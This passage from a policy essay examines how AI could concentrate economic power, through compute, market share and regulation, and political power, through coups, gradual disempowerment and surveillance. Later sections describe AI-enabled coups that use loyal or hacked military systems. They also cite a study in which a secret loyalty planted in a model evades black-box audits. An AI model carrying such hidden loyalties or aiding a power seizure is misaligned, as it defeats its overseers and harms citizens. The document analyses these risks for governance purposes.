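Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act applies to providers that place systems on the EU market, wherever they are based. But it is hard to make an anonymous owner in another country pay a fine or close a site. Still, after San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification sites in 2024, ten of the sites had gone offline or stopped serving Californians by the following summer. A site that leaves one market may continue to operate in others,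 though.

Bans are even harder to apply to open-weight models. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes tests by a European watchdog in which seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman in response to a plain request. Only 3% of tools had any moderation. If a tool can do this without modification, its provider may well be breaking the new EU ban, and an open-source licence is no defence. But the ban applies to AI systems, and someone who uploads only a model's weights may argue that a model is not yet a system.

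If a user has to retrain the model first, the original developer can call this a "significant technical modification". The ban would then apply to whoever retrained the model and offered the result as a service, if the authorities could identify them. Shultz and colleagues want the EU rules to explicitly cover the misuse of open-weight models, but even that would help only with copies that people offer to others.

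Article 5, app stores and removal duties do not affect a man who retrains a model at home for his own use. Only criminal law applies to him, and the police usually need some other reason to search his computer. In Britain, police who search it can now charge him with possessing a model designed to make CSAM, even if he has deleted every picture.

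## How AI could concentrate economic power, and how that is measured

AI could concentrate economic power if only a few companies could afford to build and run the best models. The main worry is a feedback loop in which a company with a good model earns money, buys more computing power (compute), and builds a better model that its competitors cannot match. By contrast, bans on nudification tools are hard to enforce partly because so many people can run them.

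### How a lead could sustain itself

A developer pays for research and training once, however many people use the model. If that costs $1 billion, it comes to $100 per customer with 10 million customers, but $10 with 100 million. A large company can therefore charge less than a small one and still make a profit. Ordinary software companies also benefit from size in this way, but the advantage is smaller for AI because it uses a lot of compute every time someone asks a question. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, OpenAI divided its compute about evenly in 2025 between developing models and serving users.

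The final training run may be a fairly small part of the fixed cost. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. OpenAI, by comparison, has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. A newcomer might raise enough for one training run, but not for all the experiments needed to learn how to make it succeed. This barrier gets lower when developers publish their methods or researchers change employers.

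A shortage of chips or electricity can hold back even a company with plenty of money. OpenAI's computing capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough to power about 1.5 million American homes. Companies secure this capacity years ahead, which can leave less for latecomers. But shortages can ease as manufacturers expand, and owners with spare capacity may rent it out, even to competitors. SpaceX, which bought Grok's maker xAI, now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

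Revenue then pays for the next model. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in 2026. He also notes that fierce competition from open models pushes prices down. If prices fall far enough, even a popular model may not earn enough to pay for its successor, and the company will depend on investors.

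Users provide data as well as money. Their corrections and complaints show a developer where its model fails, so a popular model may improve faster. Privacy rules limit how a company can use this data, and competitors can copy some of the improvements by training on the leading model's answers. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, says Chinese developers did this on a large scale through fraudulent accounts.

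A company that already owns a search engine or messaging app can offer its chatbot to people who were not looking for one, and may also be able to keep competing chatbots off that product. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that excluded competing chatbots from WhatsApp, and the European Commission opened its own investigation. Controlling distribution matters less where people can easily open another app, as most chatbot users can.

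In the newest part of the loop, models help their makers do research. Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though it says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Faster coding also helps less if researchers have to wait for chips to run their experiments. A company gains little advantage over competitors that can use equally good models, but it could gain a large one if it keeps its best model to itself.

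Outsiders can barely measure this effect. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation group METR had extensive access to Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Researchers at both organisations were still very uncertain how to interpret what they had seen. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how much of their research AI performs and how they divide their compute. Competition authorities could use those figures, especially if outside evaluators checked them.

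### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure is market share, a company's percentage of total sales. To describe a whole market with one number, economists often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all the companies' shares. Suppose four companies have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

The index is close to zero for a market with many tiny companies and 10,000 for a monopoly. Squaring gives large companies more weight, so the company with 40% contributes 16 times as much as the one with 10%. If the two smallest companies merged, their combined share of 30% would contribute 900 instead of 500, and the index would rise to 3,400. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, and presume that a merger there is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100.

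Sales figures can give a misleading picture of AI companies' market shares. AI developers sell some of their models through other companies' products, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that they have recorded this revenue differently. Anthropic counts all of it, whereas OpenAI counted only 20% before 2026. If customers had spent $100 on each company's models in this way before 2026, Anthropic would have recorded $100 and OpenAI $20. Anthropic would then seem to have 83% of the two companies' combined sales instead of half.

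Free models may not appear in sales figures. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. Airbnb has paid Alibaba nothing for the models, so Alibaba's share of this business is zero when measured by revenue.

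A better measure in such cases is how many important services depend on one model and how long it would take to replace. DoorDash, the food delivery company, estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months. The type of dependence matters too. Alibaba cannot switch off the copies that Airbnb runs on American servers, but it can refuse to release the next version.

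### The choice of market

A company's market share depends on which products are counted as part of the market. Competition authorities usually decide this by asking which products customers would switch to if the price rose. A bank that needs a chatbot might switch between several models, but a developer that needs 100,000 advanced chips has far fewer options.

The table applies the index to different markets. The compute figures are rough calculations from Epoch AI's estimates, and the cloud services figures use market shares from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA).

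| Market | Shares | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure in Britain, 2024 | Amazon and Microsoft, about 30–40% each | 1,800 to 3,200 from these two alone |
| The world's AI compute, by owner, 2025 | Google about 25%, four other companies about 46% together | About 1,150 to 1,700 from these five |
| Compute used by five leading AI labs, ignoring all other users, 2025 | 28, 26, 19, 16 and 10% | About 2,200 |
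| Compute used by the same five labs, as part of the world total, 2025 | Probably less than half together | Less than 600 |

The last two rows use the same estimates for the same companies but define the market differently. The market for frontier-model compute is highly concentrated, while in the market for all AI compute the labs look like large customers among many, as long as no other user is very big.

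According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, about three quarters of Google's compute comes from chips it designed itself, while the other big owners rely mainly on Nvidia. Counting only chips for sale therefore leaves out much of Google's supply and overestimates Nvidia's power over Google, though not over a start-up that can't design its own chips.

Applications are probably the least concentrated level, because a small company can build one on someone else's model. But a thousand competing apps give customers little protection if they all run on the same two models, and a regulator who examined only the apps would miss that shared dependence.

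### Evidence of concentration

Ownership of AI compute is concentrated and has become more so. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The data do not cover every owner, and the estimates are based on chips' maximum speed rather than their performance on real tasks.

However, the companies that own AI chips are not always the ones that use them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute from cloud companies. Google can give its chips to its own lab, rent them to Anthropic, or use them for search and advertising. It could therefore influence a competitor's costs, but it would lose a very large customer if it refused to rent.

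Spending plans suggest that these owners will be hard to catch. Bloomberg estimates that the same five companies have committed more than $3 trillion to future spending on data centres, leases, equipment and energy (Stanciuc, 2026, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*). Alphabet, Google's parent company, accounts for more than $1 trillion and Meta for more than $800 billion. The total should not be read as a budget for the next few years, because each company reports its commitments differently, some leases last 30 years, and some of the money is unrelated to data centres. For 2026 alone, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a figure of up to $828 billion for five tech giants.

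It is also unclear whether the spending will make these companies more powerful. It has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash than they bring in, and the consultancy Gartner warns that much of it may never pay off. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Ookla* attributes over $1 trillion of the major cloud companies' roughly $2 trillion in unfilled orders to OpenAI and Anthropic. If either lab ran out of money, its cloud providers would have expensive data centers and too few customers. Their share of the orders also gives the two labs considerable bargaining power.

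Competition authorities have found more definite problems in cloud services than in AI models. In July 2025 the CMA concluded that competition in the British cloud market was not working well, partly because customers had trouble switching, and that Amazon and Microsoft had significant market power. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the labs had to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services. They warned that the deals could make switching harder and give the cloud companies sensitive information about the labs, but did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

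### Evidence of competition

Open-weight models are the best evidence that competitors can catch up with the leading AI companies. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that they have lagged the best closed models by about four months on average since January 2026. A company that does not need the latest capabilities can therefore usually find a downloadable alternative within half a year.

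Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the House committees found both American start-ups and Fortune 500 companies adopting Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough. DoorDash alone had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Companies that use so many models do not depend on one supplier, so OpenAI and Anthropic cannot raise prices very far before these customers leave.

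This competition could weaken, though. The House committees say that leading Chinese developers are running heavy losses with state support, that new licences require some large users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's best models. The committees want to stop American companies from becoming dependent on China, so they have reason to stress these dangers. But if developers are losing money, their low prices may not last. Meta and OpenAI have also released open-weight models, but the committees found no American alternative with the same combination of price, performance and flexibility.

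The ranking of the leading companies has also changed quickly. Todd estimates that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to four-fold a year and Anthropic's ten-fold. Anthropic did this while renting less compute, with a median estimate of 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, compared with 1.7 million for OpenAI. OpenAI's early lead evidently did not let it shut out a competitor. Changes in the ranking are less reassuring if the same few companies keep swapping places, because customers still have only those few to choose from.

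Falling prices are also some evidence of competition. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index found that the price of using a model about as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. But costs fell too, and even a monopolist has reason to cut its price when its costs fall, so profit margins would be better evidence.

Anthropic's margins do not yet look like a monopolist's. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company returned to an operating loss, although revenue rose to $17 billion. *앤트로픽, 3분기 순손실 2분기 대비 65% ↓⋯매출 46.7% ↑* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the same filing, gives the loss as $567 million, after a profit in the previous quarter. But that loss is only about 3% of revenue, and a company that expects to dominate its market later may be willing to lose money now. Over the year, revenue also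 grew much faster than computing and infrastructure costs (1,127% against 382%), as we would expect from the feedback loop.

Anthropic's commitments endanger it more than its loss does. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) puts them at $895.4 billion, of which $70 billion is due within 12 months. The total equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. If growth stalled, Anthropic would need a lot of outside money or easier terms from its suppliers.

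Kaplan writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent gains in capability. If so, owning the most chips does not guarantee having the best model, and a smaller company with a good idea can catch up. backslashN (2026) concludes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that dangerous capabilities could soon spread beyond the big, easily monitored data centres. Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan's statement covers only most of the year's Claude models and that the strongest may well have used more than 10^26 operations.

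Algorithmic progress can also entrench a leading lab, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A lab cannot hide a data centre, but it can keep a good method secret, as Anthropic tried to do when it redacted METR's assessment. Algorithmic progress therefore makes compute a less reliable measure of power, but it does not show that power is widely spread.

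Compute could become a tighter constraint. Epoch AI points out that the top labs have been able to expand their compute faster than the world's total supply has grown because they started with a small share of it. Within a few years, they may use so much of the supply that they can grow only as fast as factories produce new chips. One lab's expansion would then more directly take chips from others.

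### Merger control, interoperability and public computing

Merger control works best before two competitors combine, but large technology companies have often gained influence over AI developers without buying them. In 2024, the CMA treated Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of the start-up Inflection as a merger, but allowed it because Inflection was not a strong competitor. But in March 2025, it decided that it could not investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft did not control OpenAI. Merger law can cover some unusual deals, but it does not apply when a company grows by building better products.

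Interoperability rules make it easier to change suppliers. The EU's Data Act requires cloud companies to help customers move their data and applications elsewhere, and is due to abolish switching charges in January 2027. Similar rules for AI could let a business move its stored instructions and records from one model to another. This would help where the main obstacle is the difficulty of switching, as the CMA found in cloud services, but not where there is no other good model to switch to.

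Courts can also give competitors access to distribution and data. In September 2025 a US judge barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini app, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI companies had become a serious competitive threat to its search business. This suggests generative AI can weaken an existing concentration of power while creating a new one.

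Public computing would give universities and small companies access to chips they could not otherwise afford. The EU plans "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Even if every chip were three times as fast as an H100, one gigafactory would have about a sixth of the compute that OpenAI used at the end of 2025, and many users would have to share it. Each gigafactory could support valuable research and specialised models, but probably could not help users compete with the leading AI companies at everything. Much of the money would go to Nvidia unless governments bought other chips.

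Governments can also support open-weight models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote American models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The legislation would give companies a domestic alternative, but it would also make abuse imagery harder to prevent.

### Do safety rules protect the incumbents?

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules that govern them to serve their own interests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed binding safety rules for the most advanced developers. Axios reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

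The economic argument behind the charge is sound. Much of the cost of complying with a rule is fixed, like the cost of training a model. If testing and paperwork cost $10 million a year, that is about 0.015% of revenue for a company that earns $17 billion a quarter, but 10% for a start-up that earns $100 million a year. Hugging Face made a similar complaint about the EU's Code of Practice. Established companies also have more lawyers and easier access to the officials who write the detailed rules.

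The usual reply is that the rules can exempt small companies. When Sacks made the same accusation in 2025, Amodei answered that Anthropic had supported a California law that spares small companies. The law's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Rules like these add costs for leading developers but hardly any for start-ups. Amodei has an interest in the outcome, which is a reason to examine the details closely, but it doesn't show that the rules would harm competition.

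However, the exemption has to change as the technology does. At the rough prices used above, a model that reaches the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million to train, which many start-ups can afford. The California threshold has the opposite problem, because most Claude models released in 2026 fall below it. A threshold based on revenue avoids both problems but could miss a developer that gives away a dangerous model and earns almost nothing from it.

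Sacks's objection would be much stronger against a licence that every developer needed, or a limit on how many companies may train advanced models. It would also apply to some security measures unrelated to Amodei. The House committees want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. There may be good security reasons for this, but unlike Amodei's testing rules, it would remove some of the leading American companies' cheapest competitors.

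Carefully drafted rules can reduce the conflict between safety and competition. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest limiting the compute that companies use to improve their models, but not the compute they use for safety research and serving customers. They want to protect outside access to the models partly because it spreads power. The limit would also slow the part of the feedback loop in which a company uses its best model to build the next one. But if every company were limited to the same percentage of its compute, the company with the most compute could still use the most to improve its models.

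## How AI could concentrate political power

The main political worry is that AI could replace the people a government needs to carry out its orders. As long as governments depend on those people, owning the best AI models would not by itself let anyone rule a country.

### The leverage argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Rulers have always needed many soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers.
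2. These people have leverage over their rulers because they can refuse to fight, work or pay.
3. If AI does their work, rulers no longer need them, and they lose this leverage.
4. A small group that controls the AI could therefore seize power, or keep it, with few human helpers.

Good historical evidence shows that rulers need people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that even totalitarian states need staff for their security services, and that democracies depend on most citizens voluntarily paying taxes and obeying laws. But rulers don't need everyone. A few battalions have sometimes seized power by persuading other forces not to intervene, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

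The evidence that this need gives people leverage is more mixed. In August 1991, a coup by Soviet hardliners collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building. Two years earlier, a Chinese general refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but other commanders obeyed and the army crushed the protests, so refusal works only if enough people refuse together. Kulveit and colleagues, following the sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that over longer periods states extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. A LessWrong post, also titled *Extreme power concentration*, notes that mass conscription's contribution to democracy is still debated.

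Oil states are the closest available test, because their governments can live on oil revenue instead of taxes. Kulveit and colleagues say that such governments depend less on their citizens and can buy the loyalty of elites and the military. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI, claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have treated citizens fairly generously while giving them little political power. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Oil money may therefore help undemocratic governments resist democracy without destroying democracies that already work.

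The claim that AI will remove people's leverage is mostly a forecast. Workers have received about 60% of American GDP for over a century, according to figures that Kulveit and colleagues cite, so earlier waves of automation did not make them unnecessary. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it could compete with people at nearly all mental work, whereas a loom only replaced weavers. A ruler who replaced soldiers with drones would come to depend on engineers to maintain them and factories to supply the chips, but a few thousand engineers are easier to pay and watch than an army.

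The conclusion also depends on whether anyone else could stop the group. According to the LessWrong post, scholars model a coup as a coordination problem, in which success depends on many people going along. Democracies mainly prevent coups through agreement about who the legitimate leader is, professional norms in the army, and institutions that can block one another. These protections all depend on a plotter needing many people to cooperate.

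### Seizing power with AI in place of people

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar are most concerned about AI that is openly loyal to one leader, AI with secret loyalties, and a small group having exclusive access to the most powerful AI capabilities.

Suppose a president loses an election and orders the security forces to close parliament. If the forces are people, the president has to convince thousands of them that the order is lawful or that resistance is hopeless. If they are mostly drones and autonomous vehicles programmed to follow the president's orders, there may be nobody who can refuse. The order may fail if the software is instead programmed to put the law first. The outcome then depends on a design choice that officials and contractors made years earlier, perhaps for ordinary military reasons.

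Someone could also take over military AI by hacking it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) observes that cyberattacks on an automated army would be especially attractive to a country's enemies, because a successful attack would both disable the country's defences and give the attacker control of the army. Employees of the companies that build the systems and people already in office might also plot a takeover.

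A company would find it harder to seize power than a president would, because it has no army and no legal authority. It would have to control the AI inside the government, or have such a large lead in AI that it could outwit everyone else. 80,000 Hours calls the latter "even more sci-fi" than a coup with military AI.

No one is known to have carried out a coup in any of these ways, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges that mature democracies almost never have coups. Past coups are a good reason to care about people's ability to refuse orders, but they are not evidence that AI will soon replace those people.

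### Losing influence without a seizure of power

Citizens could also lose power without anyone planning it. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between two ways people influence governments and businesses. People do so deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a product, but they also have influence simply because governments and businesses need their work and money.

The process might begin when a company replaces its staff with AI to cut costs, and its competitors have to do the same. Wages then make up a smaller share of the economy. Consumer spending now accounts for about 70% of American GDP, but businesses would have less reason to cater to people who had less to spend. The government would collect more of its revenue from AI companies and less from workers, so it would gain less from paying for schools and hospitals. The companies could use their wealth to influence laws and public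 opinion, which would make it easier to replace still more people.

Kulveit and colleagues imagine a country where life improves for a while, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to advise them, draft their laws and even explain what the law is. In a more extreme version, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people cannot afford basic necessities.

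Only part of this would be concentration of power in the usual sense. The owners of AI could gain the influence that everyone else lost, but Kulveit and colleagues also worry that people in general could lose influence to AI systems that nobody effectively controls. That would be closer to loss of control, which the EU's Code of Practice always requires signatories to assess. Much the same process could therefore count as a mandatory or an optional risk, depending on whether the power went to AI systems or their owners.

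*Position* proposes that governments tax the use of AI before they lose their incentive to help citizens. The money could replace some lost wages. But the tax would also make governments more dependent on AI companies for revenue, which is part of the problem it is supposed to solve. The tax would do more for citizens if the law required governments to pay them the money directly and was hard to repeal.

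Each step in this sequence is plausible, but nobody has shown that the whole sequence will occur. Kulveit and colleagues mainly offer a theory, supported by historical comparisons.

### Using AI to stay in power

Governments already use AI for surveillance and censorship. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) explains that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of watching large numbers of people. Software can search camera footage for a face or scan millions of messages, where a secret police force once needed officers to follow suspects and read their letters.

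The best evidence that facial-recognition AI helps a government stay in power comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared records of local unrest with government purchases of the technology. The data covered 9,267 incidents of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and almost 3 million government contracts, according to *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* (Dizikes, 2023).

Local police bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest. When unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity varies, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The estimate was larger, between 0.35 and 0.38, when the economists used only differences in unrest that they could predict from local weather, which made it less likely that something else had caused both the unrest and the purchases.

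It was harder to find out whether the AI prevented protests, because police buy more of it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make AI appear to cause unrest. Beraja and colleagues instead measured how much unrest increased when the weather favoured it. In places with one standard deviation more police AI, this increase was about a quarter smaller. Where police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the increase was about half as large. Neither cameras without AI nor AI bought by other government departments had a clear effect, so the result probably does not just reflect better local government.

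The estimate for AI alone is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of nearly half. The police also chose where to use the technology, so some unmeasured difference between places could still explain part of the result. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

They also found direct evidence for one part of the leverage argument. Police departments that bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new officers worked at desks instead of on patrol. Within two years of their first police contract in an area with recent unrest, the AI companies were producing about 49% more software and were three times as likely to start exporting. A government that buys tools of repression may therefore help improve them and make them available to other governments.

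Facial recognition is a specialised technology, and there is less evidence about general-purpose models. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) points out that language models can classify texts, analyse social networks and write code, all useful for surveillance. Russia's Oculus system, for example, detects forbidden material online and monitors people who share it. OpenAI has also reported how people close to a state could use language models to develop surveillance tools. These examples show how models could help a government watch its critics, but not how much models have increased repression.

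### How strong the support is

Surveys add some information about all three routes, though their questions often combine several harms. Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 AI experts over three rounds in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), letting them read one another's reasons and revise their answers. On average, experts in the subject gave an 18% chance that "power centralization" would cause a catastrophe by 2030, or 11% if companies and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions.

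These figures are hard to interpret as estimates of political risk. The definition of power centralization included economic inequality, and a catastrophe could be a million deaths, lasting authoritarian rule, or more than $100 billion in financial losses. An expert who expected AI to make a few people extremely rich but did not expect democracy to fail could still have given a high number.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports experts' forecasts from May and June 2026 of how many of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian by 2040. Two of the ten, China and Russia, already count as authoritarian on the index the institute used, and the other eight are democracies. The median expert expected little change by 2040, but gave about a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies would become authoritarian if AI progressed rapidly, which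 meant matching or surpassing the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. There is no earlier case of such rapid progress to check the forecast against.

The table sorts the support by type. Only entrenchment has substantial evidence from AI that governments have actually deployed.

| Route | History | Theory | Expert surveys | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure of power | Refusals by soldiers have helped defeat coups | AI could replace people who might refuse | No estimate for this route alone | No known case |
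| Gradual loss of influence | Oil states are a partial comparison | Detailed, but untested as a whole | 18% for a broader risk that includes inequality | Little direct evidence |
| Entrenchment of existing governments | Governments have long used secret police and censors | AI makes surveillance cheaper | About 25% for a shift to authoritarian rule, from any cause, if AI progresses rapidly | Police use of AI in China |

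### Why concentration of power is hard to observe

Analysts can confirm that a picture is child sexual abuse material, but no single piece of evidence proves that power has become too concentrated. A coup is visible, but by then it may be too late to stop it. In a gradual process, a ministry may replace some clerks, a court may start using AI to draft decisions, and the police may buy better cameras. None of these changes is alarming on its own, and each may have benefits. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) notes that democracies now erode more often through elected leaders extending their own powers than through classic coups, so even the political changes may look like ordinary legislation.

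Companies also know much more than outsiders about what their models can do. They use some models internally without releasing them, and 80,000 Hours warns that leaders who want more power would have reason to hide this use. Even companies with good intentions may withhold sensitive information, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's assessment. Citizens and legislators therefore may not know whether one company has pulled far ahead.

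Legitimate and illegitimate uses can involve the same system. A database that helps a government find people who qualify for benefits could help a later government find its opponents. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) describes this trade-off mathematically. The benefits and costs of a system arise whoever is in office, but its danger to democracy depends on an autocrat coming to power. In words, the expected democratic loss is:

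chance that an autocrat takes office × chance that democracy then fails × harm if it fails

Suppose the database has a net benefit of 10 units. There is a 5% chance that an autocrat will take office, the database would make that person 20 percentage points more likely to destroy democracy, and losing democracy would do 2,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 0.05 × 0.2 × 2,000 = 20 units, twice the benefit. If the chance of an autocrat were only 1%, the expected harm would be 4 units and the database would be worthwhile. These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones precisely, but the example shows how a tool with no illegitimate use today could still be a bad idea, and why reasonable people could disagree about it.

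A model may also have hidden loyalties. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that tests that only questioned the models mostly missed a secret loyalty planted in them, while checks of the training data caught it. An auditor who can only question a finished model can therefore give little assurance that it has no hidden loyalties.

### Objections to the argument

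AI might spread power instead of concentrating it. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes research on using AI in a crisis to coordinate volunteers, share local knowledge and combine citizens' preferences more fairly than ordinary voting does. It adds that badly designed tools could entrench surveillance and exclusion. Better organisation would help citizens win elections or run campaigns. It would help much less with strikes if employers no longer needed workers, so these tools would be most valuable while people still have leverage.

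Institutions may also adapt. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI agents, argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) rejects this kind of optimism. It argues that democracies already fail to control economic power, and calls it "simply delusional" to expect them to control the power of large technology companies and their AI. This is too sweeping, since democracies have broken up monopolies and taxed the rich, and pressure from several governments made X restrict Grok within weeks.

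Democratic institutions may depend on people's leverage. The LessWrong post cites the political scientist Adam Przeworski's observation that no democracy richer than Argentina was in 1975 has ever fallen, though it describes Turkey as a possible exception. All those democracies needed their citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so their record may not be a good guide to a country that no longer needs them to.

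Rivals could keep one another in check. Most powerful people would lose if a single group took control, so they have good reason to resist. But it is unclear how many rivals there will be. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, report a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that received 362 responses in the spring of 2026. Of the respondents, 46% expected that by 2035 only two or three actors would be able to build the most advanced models, while 54% expected dozens. Concentration was expected by 61% of respondents aged 35 to 49, compared with 32% of those aged 65 or older.

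If every government replaced its soldiers and officials with AI, citizens could lose leverage over all of them, even if there were dozens of rival governments and none dominated the others. Competition between companies does not guarantee public control either. According to CFR, 75% of respondents expected companies and other nonstate actors to gain leverage over the state. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrating nor spreading access to AI is automatically safe. It also argues that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment must explain why the usual ways of correcting abuses would fail. Citizens' loss of leverage is one such explanation, but it applies only if AI has replaced a large share of the people rulers need.

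One objection to these scenarios is that they assume very strong AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence. Mass unemployment might cause unrest, or reduce spending so much that investment in AI stops. This is a serious objection to the gradual route, and a similar one applies to coups that need almost no human helpers. It has little force against entrenchment, since Chinese police were already using facial recognition in the 2010s.

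### Proposed safeguards

80,000 Hours wants companies to disclose what their AI can do, how they use it and what safeguards they have. Disclosure would help outsiders notice if a company kept a much stronger model for itself. Full publication could help competitors or criminals, but companies could give auditors and legislators more detail than they give the public. 80,000 Hours also wants stronger protection for employees who report wrongdoing.

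Another proposal is for companies to share access to the best models, widely when this is safe and otherwise with several trusted groups, such as auditors and members of a legislature. No single group would have a large advantage. Releasing the weights would spread access furthest, but it would make abuse imagery harder to prevent. Hosted access avoids much of this problem, but the company could still cut users off.

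Developers can also train their models to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power. Some publish the principles their models are supposed to follow. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, instructs its model Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. If such training works, AI could preserve some of the protection that human refusal has provided.

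But a company can rewrite its principles or secretly train another model without them. 80,000 Hours therefore also recommends testing the principles for gaps, auditing models for secret loyalties, and improving security so that nobody can tamper with training. Some cases will also be hard to judge. A government that claims emergency powers after an attack may have good reasons or may be using the attack as an excuse, and a model may not have enough information to tell which. A rule against helping to cancel an election would be much easier to apply.

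Military AI needs stricter limits because it can use force. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* suggests building in safeguards against taking part in coups, principles against attacking civilians, and a requirement that several people independently authorise extreme actions. Requiring several approvals adds little protection if a president can dismiss everyone whose approval is necessary. Similarly, *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* argues that dividing control of computer systems helps only if no single coalition can disable every means of recovery.

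The EU's AI Act restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as finding missing people and preventing terrorist attacks. It does not apply to AI systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which include many of the systems that would matter most in a coup.

80,000 Hours warns that a safeguard such as closer government supervision of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. Officials who want more power may also remove safeguards that limit them. Dividing supervision among legislatures, courts and outside auditors is therefore safer than giving it all to one ministry.

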